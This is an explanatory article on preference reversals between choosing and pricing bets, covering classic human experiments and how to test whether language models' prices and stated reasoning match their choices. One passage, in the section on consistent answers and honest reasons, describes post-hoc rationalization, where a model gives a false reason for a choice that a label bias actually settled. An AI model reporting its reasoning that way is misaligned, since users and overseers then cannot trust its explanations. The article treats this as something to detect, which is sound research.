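# Whether language models' stated reasoning about risk matches the choices they make

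## Bets, prices and what counts as a reversal

A preference reversal is a systematic conflict between two ways of finding out which of two options someone prefers. In the classic case, the options are a bet that will probably pay a modest sum and a riskier bet that will probably pay nothing but might pay a large sum. People often choose the safer bet but put a higher cash price on the riskier one. Psychologists reported this pattern in 1971, and economists began studying it at the end of that decade.

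People now put both kinds of question to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They ask which job offer to take, and what a used car or a sales lead is worth. Along with its answer, a model often gives a calculation, states a probability or describes itself as cautious. Users can check this text before acting on the advice, but doing so helps little if the text does not predict the model's choices. Testing whether it does takes a little decision theory, because some answers that look contradictory are consistent.

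### One pair of bets

The same two bets will serve throughout. The P-bet pays $10 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. The D-bet pays $40 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. (The older literature writes "$-bet" for the D-bet.)

The expected value of a bet is the sum of each payoff times its probability. For the P-bet that is 0.8 × $10 = $8, and for the D-bet 0.2 × $40 = $8. Over many plays, both would pay about $8 per play, so a risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average, has no reason to favour either.

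Someone who needs $10 for the train home will prefer an 80% chance of $10 (the P-bet) to a 20% chance of $40 (the D-bet), even though both bets have an expected value of $8. Expected utility theory allows for this by replacing each sum of money with its utility, meaning how much that sum is worth to the person, before averaging. Textbooks often use the square root of the sum as its utility. The D-bet's prize is four times the P-bet's, but √40 is only twice √10, so the P-bet has the higher expected utility, at 0.8 × √10 ≈ 2.530 compared with 0.2 × √40 ≈ 1.265 for the D-bet.

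The price of a bet is its certainty equivalent, the sure amount that someone values as much as the bet. With square-root utility, the certainty equivalent is the square of the expected utility, so the P-bet is worth $6.40 and the D-bet $1.60. Both amounts are below the bets' expected value of $8, which is what makes this utility function risk-averse.

| | Expected value | Certainty equivalent, risk averse (√x) | Certainty equivalent, risk neutral (x) | Certainty equivalent, risk seeking (x²) |
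|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-bet: $10 with probability 0.8 | $8.00 | $6.40 | $8.00 | $8.94 |
| D-bet: $40 with probability 0.2 | $8.00 | $1.60 | $8.00 | $17.89 |

The risk-averse person chooses the P-bet, the risk seeker chooses the D-bet, and each puts a higher price on the bet they chose. The same would happen with any bets, because the certainty equivalent is the sum of money whose utility equals the bet's expected utility. More money always has more utility, so the bet with the higher expected utility must also have the higher certainty equivalent. Someone who maximizes expected utility will therefore never reverse, whatever their attitude to risk.

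Suppose a model picks the P-bet over the D-bet, then prices the P-bet at $7 and the D-bet at $9. If those prices are its certainty equivalents, the model values the P-bet the same as a sure $7 and the D-bet the same as a sure $9. Preferring the P-bet then amounts to preferring $7 to $9, which no attitude to risk can explain.

An elicitation procedure is a way of asking for a preference, such as a choice, a price, a rating or a self-description. Preference reversals violate procedure invariance, which Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (2012, first published in 1990) describe in *The Causes of Preference Reversal* as the assumption in rational-choice models that equivalent procedures should yield the same ranking of the options. In *The construction of preference*, Slovic (1995) asked in what sense preferences exist at all if the ranking depends on the method of asking.

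### A lower expected value is not a contradiction

If the D-bet's prize rises from $40 to $50, its expected value becomes $10, compared with $8 for the P-bet. But with square-root utility, its certainty equivalent rises only to $2, still far below the P-bet's $6.40. So a model that correctly calculates and states both expected values, then takes the P-bet, is not being inconsistent, because risk aversion can explain the choice.

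A reasoning-choice mismatch is a choice that contradicts the conclusion of the reasoning written with it. For example, a model might write that it would maximize expected value, or that the D-bet was better, and then pick the P-bet. The numbers $8 and $10 alone are not enough for a mismatch, because they are not a conclusion.

The distinction matters when reading published results because many experiments score models against a risk-neutral benchmark. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compares 20 models with *economicus*, an idealized agent that always takes the higher expected payoff. A model's distance from *economicus* measures how far it departs from risk neutrality, but that distance alone can't establish whether the model contradicted anything it wrote.

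### Four comparisons

The complaint that a model "says one thing and does another" can refer to at least four different comparisons, and evidence about one settles little about the others.

The classic comparison is between choices and prices. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) defines a choice task as one where a person picks one of two options, and a valuation task as one where the person states a number that makes two options equally good. The simplest valuation task asks for a certainty equivalent, the sure amount a person considers as good as a bet. An experimenter can ask for it outright or use a multiple price list, which sets the same bet against a rising series of sure amounts and records where the person switches from the bet to the cash. O'Donoghue and colleagues count a price list as a valuation even though it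 consists of choices, and people do not always treat a choice in a list as they treat the same choice alone. A tester who reports a model's "prices" should therefore say how the model gave them.

A single answer is enough to compare a written calculation with a choice, if it contains both. Ge and colleagues asked for either no explanation, a single sentence, or a brief mathematical justification. This design can show whether asking for a calculation changes the choice. To check whether the choice follows from the calculation, someone has to read what the model wrote and identify the conclusion, if there is one.

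The running bets state their probabilities, so they can't be used to compare a model's reported probability with its decision. That comparison needs an uncertain event whose probability the model estimates itself. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) gives the example of a model that puts an event at 60% and then refuses a bet on it at 2:1 odds. At that probability, staking $1 to win $2 gains 0.6 × $2 − 0.4 × $1 = $0.80 on average, and the bet would break even at a probability of one third. Refusing is still the right decision at 60% if losing $1 matters more than one and a half times as much to the model as winning $2.

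Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, make the source of the difficulty explicit. In expected utility theory an agent takes the action *a* that maximizes

Σ P(θ) × u(*a*, θ),

where θ runs over the possible states of the world, P(θ) is the agent's belief that θ is the true state, and u(*a*, θ) is the utility of taking *a* if it is. Belief and preference enter the sum together, so a single odd decision could come from either. Yamin and colleagues think it hard to justify assuming a particular utility function for a model, and they look instead for tests that would hold whatever the utilities were.

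The remaining comparison is between how a model describes its attitude to risk and what it advises or does. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, gave 54 models questionnaires about their willingness to take risks, choices between a lottery and a sure payment, and open-ended dilemmas that real people had written about their own lives. In the lottery prompts, a user had received an offer and asked which option to pick, so the models were giving advice. People may take risks that they would advise others against. Similarly, a model's self-description could predict its advice but not what it does when it acts for itself, or the other way round.

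Fish and colleagues score a lottery answer by subtracting the expected value from the certainty equivalent, so a negative score means risk aversion. For small lotteries they divide this difference by the prize, and for large ones by the expected value. For the square-root chooser above, dividing by the expected value gives −0.2 for the P-bet and −0.8 for the D-bet, while dividing by the prize gives −0.16 for both. Risk scores from studies that use different divisors are therefore not directly comparable.

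### Putting the questions to a model

A language model generates its answer in small pieces of text called tokens, drawing each at random from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it. Because of this sampling, the same prompt can produce the P-bet on one run and the D-bet on the next. A setting called temperature controls how varied the draws are, and a value of 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged. Ge and colleagues sent each prompt ten times at temperature 1 and found that fifty repetitions changed little. Testers cannot always choose the temperature. UK AISI's *Reasoning*, a documentation page for the testing software of Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol reject any temperature value.

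Because a model's answers are sampled, experiments measure proportions, and a single conflict between a choice and a price proves very little. If a model picks the P-bet on 70% of runs and prices it higher on 70% of runs, it favors the P-bet equally under both procedures. Yet a choice and a pair of prices drawn independently will disagree 42% of the time, with half of those conflicts in each direction. This is why the definition of a preference reversal includes the word "systematic". Even a lopsided pattern is not conclusive, since O'Donoghue and colleagues show that people with perfectly stable preferences, measured with noise, need not choose the safer option exactly as often as they price it higher.

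A separate call is a query that carries no memory of earlier queries. Such calls are easy to arrange because programs can query models through interfaces that work without memory. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, describes its main interface as stateless, meaning that anyone who wants a continuing conversation must send the whole history each time. People remember earlier questions, so asking someone for a probability can alter the decision that follows. Yamin and colleagues avoid this problem with models by asking for beliefs and decisions in separate contexts.

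Testing self-reports and behaviour in separate sessions can change the result. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) describes earlier work in which self-reported risk attitude and risky behaviour agreed weakly within one session and did not agree across separate sessions. Some of the agreement within a session may therefore have arisen because the earlier answer was still in the model's context.

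Using separate calls also has a drawback. The tester can't match a particular choice to a particular valuation, so the test compares distributions of answers, whereas the classic human studies compared one person's answers. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a LessWrong forum post about four models from 2026, acknowledges this. Its test used one set of calls for the choice, another for the P-bet's price and a third for the D-bet's, with ten samples of each.

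Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the text that a model produces on the way to an answer. Some models produce it only when the prompt asks for an explanation. Reasoning models produce it before all or nearly all answers, but testers often cannot read it. OpenAI says its reasoning tokens are not visible through its interface. Anthropic returns at most a summary and states that the visible text "is never the raw chain of thought". Some models with public weights, such as DeepSeek's R1, output the original text. A claim that "the reasoning" agreed with the choice could therefore refer to the original text, a summary of it, or an explanation in the final answer.

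Hidden reasoning can also carry over between questions. By default, OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 did not carry reasoning from earlier turns into the next one, but the GPT-5.6 models do whenever the request gives access to those turns. If a tester asks for a choice and then for prices in the same conversation, the model may be able to reread its reasoning about the choice, which the tester has never seen.

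Reasoning settings govern how much of this text a model generates. Companies typically offer a scale of effort from "low" to "high" or "max", but the ends of the scale are often unreliable guides to whether a model reasons at all. According to UK AISI, reasoning cannot be switched off in several recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was running low-effort requests at high effort. The GPT-5.6 models treat the setting as a ceiling, so even at high effort they may not reason at all on a prompt that seems easy. A choice between two simple bets may well be such a prompt. The LessWrong post fairly calls these settings "bundles, not clean mechanisms". A tester should record the number of reasoning tokens for every call where the interface reports it.

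### Consistent answers and honest reasons

A model's written reasoning is faithful if it reports the factors that produced the choice. Procedure invariance concerns only whether the model's choices and prices rank the bets the same way, so a model can have either property without the other.

Suppose a model chooses the P-bet over the D-bet because the P-bet is more likely to pay, and gives that as its reason. When asked to price each bet, it starts from the top prize and reduces it for the chance of losing, and it says so. It reduces the P-bet from $10 to $7 and the D-bet from $40 to $9, so the D-bet gets the higher price. The two rankings conflict because the model used a different method for each question, although it described both methods accurately.

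A model might favour whatever is labelled "Option A", and the tester might happen to give the P-bet that label in every prompt. The model then chooses the P-bet, prices it higher, and explains both answers by saying that it dislikes risk. Its choice and its prices rank the bets the same way, but its stated reason is false. This is post-hoc rationalization, reasoning that justifies a choice settled by something else. Swapping the labels would reveal their effect, but a tester who never swaps them will see a model that seems consistently risk-averse.

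The reversal rate, whether low or high, does not establish whether a model's explanations are true. A mismatch between reasoning and choice is more informative about faithfulness, because if the reasoning concludes in favour of the D-bet and the model then answers "P-bet", that conclusion cannot have determined the answer. The absence of mismatches is much weaker evidence, because a rationalization would also match the choice. To find out whether the reasoning affects the choice, researchers have to change the reasoning and see whether the choice changes.

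## What the experiments on people found

The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic had found that people's choices between bets depended mostly on the probabilities, while the prices people put on bets depended mostly on the amounts of money. If that was right, there should be pairs of bets in which people would choose one and put a higher price on the other. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), they set out to build pairs that would produce this reversal.

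In one of their pairs, the first bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the second had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their expected values are almost equal, at $3.95 and $3.94.

### The 1971 experiments

In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose which bet in each pair they would rather play, with no real money at stake. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets again, one at a time. For each bet, they imagined owning a ticket to play it and named the lowest price they would sell the ticket for.

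The students chose the P-bet about half the time. In 83% of those cases, they then put a higher price on the D-bet. When they chose the D-bet, they priced the P-bet higher only 6% of the time, so the conflict was systematic.

| Experiment | People | Price asked for | Payoffs | P-bet choices followed by a higher price for the D-bet | D-bet choices followed by a higher price for the P-bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
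| 1 | 173 | Selling | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 2 | 66 | Buying | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 3 | 14 | Selling | Real | 56% | 11% |

Students who reversed their preference had felt about as sure of their choice as those who didn't, which suggests they weren't choosing arbitrarily between bets they liked equally. Lichtenstein and Slovic asked students how strongly they preferred each chosen bet, on a scale from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"). The average rating was 3.10 among students who chose the P-bet but then priced the other bet higher, and 3.06 among those who chose the P-bet and priced it higher.

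In the second experiment, people gave the highest price they would pay to play each bet, and the effect was much smaller. Sellers in the first experiment had asked, on average, $3.56 more than the D-bets' expected value, while buyers in the second offered roughly the expected value. Selling prices are also a better test of expected utility theory, because the theory allows choices to conflict with buying prices but not with honest selling prices. Someone who pays $5 for a bet is $5 poorer whatever happens, and being poorer can change how they feel about the risk.

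The third experiment was small but careful. Fourteen students received long individual instructions, then played for real money on a roulette wheel. Each student saw every pair three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier choices before the final one. They set prices over three rounds in the same way. Six still reversed every time they chose the P-bet, and five more did so some of the time.

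Lichtenstein and Slovic then interviewed eleven of the fourteen and tried to talk them out of the inconsistency between their choices and their prices. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three changed an answer only after the experimenter showed them a "money pump". For example, someone might prefer the P-bet but price it at $7 and the D-bet at $9. The experimenter sells them the D-bet for $9, swaps it for the P-bet they prefer, and buys the P-bet back for $7. They have then lost $2 and own neither bet, and the experimenter can repeat the trades. The other two students heard this argument and still refused to change their answers.

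The interviews also suggested a cause. Some students talked only about probabilities when explaining their choices, and about the amount they could win when explaining their prices. One defended a price by pointing out that it was less than half the prize. When the experimenter noted that the chance of winning was far below one half, the student admitted ignoring the odds when setting the price, though not when choosing.

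In 1973 the same two psychologists reported a replication at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where gamblers played with their own money. The gamblers also reversed their preferences, which makes it hard to attribute the effect to inexperience with betting.

### How to get an honest selling price

People asked for the lowest price they would accept may name a higher one out of habit, as they might when selling a used car. If so, a high price for the D-bet may not be evidence of what they think it is worth.

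Lichtenstein and Slovic's third experiment dealt with this by using a procedure that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak had published in 1964. In this procedure, the owner of a bet states a selling price, and a random draw then produces an offer. If the offer is at least as high as the stated price, the owner sells the bet for the full offer. If the offer is lower, the owner keeps the bet and plays it.

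The stated price determines whether the owner sells the bet but not how much the owner receives, so the owner gains nothing by bargaining. Suppose the P-bet is worth $7 to its owner, and offers are equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $10. The owner does best to state $7, because stating $9 could mean turning down an offer of $8, and stating $5 could mean having to sell for $6.

The penalty for misstating the price is small, however. The owner who states $9 loses only if the offer falls between $7 and $9, which happens one time in five, and then loses $1 on average. Overstating the price by $2 therefore costs an average of 20 cents. The procedure rewards honesty, but someone who finds the bet hard to value has little reason to work out an accurate price. The procedure is also confusing at first, and Lichtenstein and Slovic gave each student up to twelve practice rounds.

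### Two economists try to make the effect disappear

Economists had good reason to hope that the psychologists had made a mistake, because a theory that predicts behaviour from a single ranking has a serious problem if people's rankings depend on how they are asked. David Grether and Charles Plott, both at Caltech, listed thirteen possible explanations for the earlier results, including that students might have suspected the experimenters of playing tricks because they were psychologists. Grether and Plott designed experiments to eliminate as many of these explanations as they could, and published the results in 1979 as *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*.

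A more serious worry was that people don't think hard about imaginary money. Grether and Plott paid one group a flat fee and a second group according to its decisions. They based the second group's payment on a single decision picked at random, which ruled out another possible explanation, that people take more risks after winning money. Participants made some choices before the pricing task and some after it, in case the order mattered.

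When people chose the P-bet, they still put a higher price on the D-bet 56% of the time without real stakes and 70% of the time with them. But the paid group chose the P-bet less often, so these reversals made up a similar share of all pairs in both groups, at 27% without real stakes and 25% with them. It is safer to conclude that paying people did not reduce reversals than to conclude, as readers often do, that it increased them.

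In a second experiment, Grether and Plott asked some participants what amount of money would be as good as the bet, without mentioning buying or selling. This should have removed any habit of bargaining, but people still chose one bet and put a higher value on the other. Grether and Plott had set out to discredit the psychologists' result, but their experiments produced strong evidence for it.

### Preferences that run in a circle

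Over the next decade, researchers argued about what had gone wrong. One possibility is that people price the bets honestly but have circular, or intransitive, preferences. A person might prefer the P-bet to the D-bet, the D-bet to $8, and $8 to the P-bet. An honest person with these preferences would price the D-bet above $8 and the P-bet below $8.

Regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden developed in the early 1980s, explains how that could happen. In this theory, how people feel about an outcome depends partly on what they would have received from the option they rejected, so the value of a bet changes with the option it is compared with.

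A small calculation shows how choices can form a circle. Suppose a person draws one ball from 100 numbered balls. The P-bet pays $10 on balls 1 to 80, and a slightly modified D-bet pays $22 on balls 1 to 30. Suppose also that regret grows with the square of the amount missed, and that the person picks whichever option has less total regret.

- Between the two bets, taking the P-bet means missing $12 on 30 balls, for a total of 30 × 144 = 4,320. Taking the D-bet means missing $10 on 50 balls, which comes to 5,000. The person takes the P-bet.
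- Between the D-bet and a sure $8, taking the cash means missing $14 on 30 balls, or 5,880. Taking the D-bet means missing $8 on 70 balls, or 4,480. The person takes the D-bet.
- Between the P-bet and a sure $8, taking the bet means missing $8 on 20 balls, or 1,280. Taking the cash means missing $2 on 80 balls, or 320. The person takes the cash.

On this account, people price their options correctly, but their preferences are not transitive. Economists would then have to give up the idea that people rank their options at all.

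### A pricing procedure that stops working

Other researchers blamed the experiment rather than people's preferences. Charles Holt in 1986, and Edi Karni and Zvi Safra in 1987, pointed out that the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure guarantees honest prices only if people obey expected utility theory, in particular its independence axiom. This axiom requires that a preference between two options stay the same when each becomes part of a larger lottery, with everything else held equal.

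The procedure never offers anyone a sure amount. If offers are spread evenly from $0 to $10, an owner who states $7 for the P-bet has a 30% chance of selling it for a random sum between $7 and $10, and a 70% chance of playing it. Choosing a price therefore means choosing a lottery. Many people place a special value on certainty, which violates independence. Such a person might swap the P-bet for a guaranteed $7 and yet state a different price in this procedure. Uzi Segal added in 1988 that even when independence holds, the stated price could differ from what the bet is worth to its owner, if people do not combine the probabilities of a two-stage lottery in the standard way.

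If this explanation is right, the stated prices are not certainty equivalents, so the "reversal" compares a choice with a number that measures something else. Paying people for one randomly selected decision, as Grether and Plott did, raises the same problem.

*Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals* (Collins and James, 2015) describes two experiments that changed how people were paid. In 1989 Cox and Epstein had people price both bets in a pair, then play the one they had priced higher and sell the other for a fixed fee. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman used prices only to rank the bets. At the end, a random draw picked either the choice or the pair of prices, and the participant played the bet they had chosen or priced higher. Neither design required anyone to trade at a random offer, yet people still reversed in both, so the payment procedure may explain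 some reversals but cannot explain them all.

### A sure amount between the two prices

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman also found a simple way to tell whether people had circular preferences or had priced the bets badly. They asked people to choose between the bets, to price each one, and to choose between each bet and a sum of cash fixed in advance.

Suppose someone chooses the P-bet over the D-bet but prices the P-bet at $7 and the D-bet at $9. They are then offered a choice between each bet and a sure $8. If their prices are right, they should take the D-bet over the $8 and the $8 over the P-bet, which makes their preferences circular. If they take the $8 over the D-bet, they priced the D-bet too high. These two choices can combine in four ways, and the reversals in the 1990 results were split very unevenly among them.

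| D-bet or $8? | P-bet or $8? | What went wrong | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-bet | $8 | Preferences are intransitive | 10.0% |
| $8 | $8 | D-bet priced too high | 65.5% |
| D-bet | P-bet | P-bet priced too low | 6.1% |
| $8 | P-bet | D-bet too high and P-bet too low | 18.4% |

People had overpriced the D-bet in about 84% of the reversals (the second and fourth rows combined). Regret theory and related theories could explain at most a tenth of the reversals. Procedure invariance typically fails, because the same person values the D-bet at more than $8 when naming a price and at less than $8 when choosing.

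The method can classify a reversal only when the fixed cash amount falls between the two prices, so the percentages describe only those reversals. "Overpriced" here means "priced higher than the person's choices imply", because the analysis takes choices as the standard. One could equally say that people undervalue the D-bet when they choose, although the choices do at least agree with one another in 90% of these cases.

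### Why prices follow the prize

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman's favoured explanation for the overpricing was scale compatibility, the idea that a feature of an option carries more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. Prices and prizes are both in dollars, so the prize gets extra weight when people set a price. A choice has no units, so the prize loses this advantage over the probability.

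The general version of the idea, which Tversky, Sattath and Slovic had set out in 1988, is called contingent weighting. It holds that people do combine the features of an option into an overall value, but with weights that depend on the question. A toy model with the usual two bets ($10 with probability 0.8 and $40 with probability 0.2) makes this concrete. Let the value of a bet be

probability × prize^θ,

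where θ is the weight on the prize. The D-bet has four times the P-bet's prize and a quarter of its probability, so the two bets tie when θ is exactly 1. Below 1 the P-bet comes out ahead, and above 1 the D-bet does. If someone uses θ = 0.5 when choosing, they take the P-bet. If they use θ = 1.1 when pricing, they value the P-bet at $8.16 and the D-bet at $9.26. Either weight alone would describe a perfectly consistent person. The reversal comes from switching between them.

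Lichtenstein and Slovic had proposed that people set a price by starting from the amount to win and adjusting it downward for everything else. The P-bet needs only a small adjustment because it nearly always pays, but the D-bet needs a large one, and people stop adjusting too soon.

Their second experiment had 49 pairs of bets, enough to check which features mattered. The bigger the D-bet's prize was relative to the P-bet's, the more people priced the D-bet higher, with a correlation of 0.55. The same ratio had no relation to their choices (−0.03). Differences in the possible loss affected choices but had no comparable effect on prices. People chose the P-bet 73% of the time when the D-bet carried the larger possible loss, and 34% of the time when the P-bet did.

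That last finding is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of scale compatibility, which predicts that a loss should weigh more heavily in prices than in choices because it is also in dollars. The idea that people start from the prize and adjust too little for everything else, including the loss, explains the result better. The two ideas are compatible, and both predict an inflated price for the D-bet, but matching units cannot be the full explanation. Independent evidence still supports a role for money. When Slovic, Griffin and Tversky replaced the cash prizes with things like a dinner for two, which don't translate directly into a price, reversals became much less common.

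### Risk attitudes that depend on the question

The same distortion can appear without a preference reversal between two bets. Economists often describe attitudes to risk with a "fourfold pattern". People tend to seek risk when a gain is unlikely and avoid it when a gain is likely, and they do the opposite for losses. This pattern explains why one person might buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

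Harbaugh, Krause and Vesterlund (2010), in *The Fourfold Pattern of Risk Attitudes in Choice and Pricing Tasks*, tested whether the pattern appears both when people price gambles and when they choose between a gamble and its expected value. With real payoffs and the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, people's prices followed the pattern, but their choices about the same kind of gamble did not. The difference appeared both between groups and within individuals, and it remained when participants could review and change their answers. Harbaugh and colleagues note that pricing is the more complex task and suggest that mental effort may make such anomalies worse.

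A researcher who only asks people to price bets might report that they like long shots, while one who only asks them to choose between bets would see little sign of this. Neither would find an inconsistency in their own data.

Choices do not always look more cautious than prices. In a large collection of earlier experiments, O'Donoghue and colleagues found that people picked the safer option more often than their valuations implied in roughly 70 to 80% of cases, though most of these gaps were small enough for stable preferences and noisy answers to explain. But when they linked individual people's choices to those same people's valuations, choices showed more risk aversion in about half of the 84 datasets and valuations showed more in the other half. Choices tended to be more cautious when people compared a sure amount with a two-outcome bet, while valuations tended to be more cautious when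 the bet had three outcomes. The analysis assumes that preferences and errors follow normal distributions, so its findings are tentative, but it suggests that the classic result is specific to a particular kind of bet.

### Asking for a probability instead of a price

If the problem comes from having people state a bet's worth in dollars, asking for the answer in another unit should change the result. One alternative is a probability equivalent, where the experimenter picks a fixed prize and asks what chance of winning it would be as good as the bet.

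In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) ran this comparison with 151 people. They used three safe bets, such as a 94% chance of $4.75, and three risky ones, such as a 19% chance of $23.50, all with expected values between $4.41 and $4.50. Everyone chose between pairs of bets and valued each bet using a price list. The researchers randomly assigned participants to either the traditional list, which contains sums of money, or a list of chances of winning $24.

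People favoured the safe bets by a wide margin when they chose between bets directly. When they stated the bets' values in money, they valued the risky bets more highly on average, which is the familiar reversal. When they stated the values in probabilities, they valued the safe bets more highly on average, so the reversal disappeared. The medians showed nearly the same pattern.

Shubatt and Yang attribute this to the difficulty of comparing each bet with the items in the list. When people can't tell where a bet belongs, they tend to place it closer to the middle. Of the usual two bets, the D-bet could be worth from $0 to $40, so the middle is $20, far above its expected value of $8. The P-bet could be worth from $0 to $10, so the middle is $5, which is below $8. Uncertainty therefore raises the D-bet's price and lowers the P-bet's. The D-bet is harder to place because it looks so unlike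 a sum of cash.

Suppose people are instead asked what chance of winning $40 would be as good as each bet. The D-bet is easy to answer for, since it is itself a 20% chance of winning $40. The P-bet is now the hard one. Its answer could lie anywhere from 0 to 80%, and the middle of that range is 40%, twice the 20% chance that would match the bet's expected value. This time, answers for the P-bet drift upward.

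Scale compatibility predicts the same flip, because an answer in probabilities should give extra weight to the probability of winning, so the flip alone does not favour either explanation. Shubatt and Yang also measured how unsure people felt. Participants reported 56% more uncertainty about the risky bets than about the safe ones when valuing them in money, and 16% less when valuing them in probabilities, as Shubatt and Yang's account requires. People who felt more unsure than average also reversed about 16 percentage points more often, but with a p-value of 0.065 this difference could fairly easily be chance.

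The same reversal appeared in choices that involved no gambling. Another 152 people chose between smaller payments due soon and larger payments due much later, for example $8.25 in 30 days or $27 in 750 days. They tended to choose the sooner payment but to put a higher present value on the later one. When they answered in days of delay instead of dollars, they again favored the sooner payment. Because both payments were certain, regret about losing a bet can hardly explain this reversal.

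A third experiment, with 302 people, concerned the fourfold pattern. When people valued bets in money, they overvalued those with a small chance of winning and undervalued those with a large chance. The pattern reversed when they valued bets in probabilities. Part of what economists have measured as a human attitude to risk therefore seems to come from asking for answers in dollars.

Collins and James adapted the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure so that people started with cash and named the chance of winning that would persuade them to give it up. This too reduced reversals, but fewer reversals don't make the probability question the right one. The estimates of people's risk aversion from the different procedures were uncorrelated, and more erratic behaviour within a procedure sometimes went with fewer reversals between procedures. Collins and James point out that a valuation task that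 matches choice better is enough to get rid of reversals, even if people are no more rational.

### Designing a test for another subject

Most of these precautions are easy to copy. The bets should have nearly equal expected values, and the D-bet's prize should be several times the P-bet's. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's second experiment, the pair that worked best had prizes of $9.20 and $1.10, and 40 of 66 people reversed on it. The D-bet in that pair also had the larger possible loss, which pushed people toward choosing the P-bet. Leaving losses out, as Shubatt and Yang did, makes the results easier to interpret. The tester should report reversals in both directions.

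The valuation question should ask for a selling price or for the sum that is exactly as good as the bet. A buying price can differ from these without the subject being inconsistent. If the subject chooses from a list, the write-up should give the list's range, because an unsure subject may just pick the middle. Running some trials with a different range would help check for this.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman's sure amount is probably the most useful addition. Without it, a tester can report that choices and prices disagree but not which of the answers is out of line. The amount has to fall between the two prices, so the easiest approach is to collect some prices first and then set the amount, or to offer several amounts. Two extra choices per pair are then enough to fill in the table above.

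A tester can check whether the reversal depends on money by also asking for each bet's value as a probability, meaning the chance of winning a fixed prize that would be worth as much as the bet. Shubatt and Yang set that prize at $24, close to the prizes of their risky bets. This made the risky bets easy to value and the safe ones hard, so a different prize may not give the same result.

The order of the tasks and the position of the bets also need attention. The first 1971 experiment always asked for choices before prices. Shubatt and Yang randomized the order of the two tasks, and Lichtenstein and Slovic's third experiment varied which bet appeared on top. Where possible, the tester should also collect choices and valuations from the same subject and keep them linked. O'Donoghue and colleagues found that this gave a far more sensitive test than comparing group percentages.

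Real payment is the easiest feature of the classic experiments to leave out of a test. Grether and Plott's participants reversed their preferences whether or not money depended on their answers, so a tester who finds reversals with imaginary bets need not assume that the lack of real money caused them.

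## Asking a language model to choose and to price the same options

The classic experiment needs little adaptation for a language model. The tester describes two bets in a prompt and asks which one the model prefers, then uses other prompts to ask for the price of each bet. The tester can repeat the same question hundreds of times. But models also have biases that can look like preferences, such as picking whichever option comes first, and much of the design is meant to detect them.

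### Choosing the bets

Most pairs should have nearly equal expected values, as in the running example ($10 with probability 0.8 and $40 with probability 0.2). The LessWrong study *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, which follows the 1971 design closely, used 28 pairs with top prizes between $10.04 and $32.65. Some pairs had almost equal expected values, and in others either the P-bet or the D-bet had a modestly higher one.

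The unequal pairs are included because a model that calculates that two bets have the same expected value may choose between them based on something trivial, such as the label. If the D-bet is worth a dollar more on average, and the model prices it higher but still picks the P-bet, indifference is a much weaker explanation.

All these bets were designed to be close, so the results are weak evidence of how often a model would contradict itself on options that differ a lot. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) similarly argues that when models judge the quality of text, the comparisons that contribute most to overall inconsistency figures are often the ones that matter least for getting the ranking right.

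The set also needs pairs in which one bet dominates, meaning it is better whatever the subject's attitude to risk. For example, an 80% chance of $10 dominates a 70% chance of $9. A model that chooses or prices these wrongly is probably misreading the bets or failing to follow the answer format, so its conflicts on the other pairs would be weak evidence about its preferences. The LessWrong study included eight dominance checks.

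### Wording the questions

The tester has to decide whether the model may decline to choose. Forcing a choice can make indifference look like preference, but a model that is allowed to decline may do so too often for the test to be informative. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which is unrelated to the similarly titled work by Ge and colleagues, compared the values that 24 models endorsed in the abstract with the choices they made in concrete scenarios. Allowing a neutral answer to the abstract questions made the models' stated values match their choices much more closely. When the scenarios also allowed neutral answers, many models kept answering "Depends" or "Equal Preference", and the correlation fell to around zero or below. A reasonable compromise is to force the choice in the main run and allow "indifferent" in a smaller one, to see how many of the forced choices reflected little or no preference.

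As with people, researchers should ask a model for a selling price or an equally good sure amount, not a buying price. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) instead measures the certainty equivalent by giving the model $100 and asking for the most it would pay to take part in the gamble, which is a buying price.

A language model's buying and selling prices for the same item can differ greatly, and in the opposite direction from those in human experiments. People usually ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested small and mid-sized open models on everyday objects such as a mug and a notebook. In one prompt, they told the model it had just been given the item and asked for the lowest price it would accept. In another, they told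 the model it did not own the item and asked for the highest price it would pay. Every model they tested gave a lower price as a seller than as a buyer. Qwen3-4B's average selling price was $5.17, and its average buying price was $7.89.

Tak and colleagues suspected that the model treated selling as getting rid of something unwanted, so they tried two more selling prompts on Qwen3-4B. When the owner in the prompt wanted to get rid of the item, the average price fell to $3.84. When the item was a gift that somebody else had asked to buy, the price was $4.13, still far below the buying price. They also suggested that training models to be helpful teaches them to set a "fair" price, but they did not test this.

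This test used mugs rather than bets, and larger models may behave differently, but the wording alone changed the value of the same object by about a third. If the models in a reversal test also set low selling prices, a high selling price for the D-bet can hardly come from haggling, which was a concern with human subjects. Asking in some of the calls for a sure amount that is as good as the bet would check whether the selling frame affects the two bets differently.

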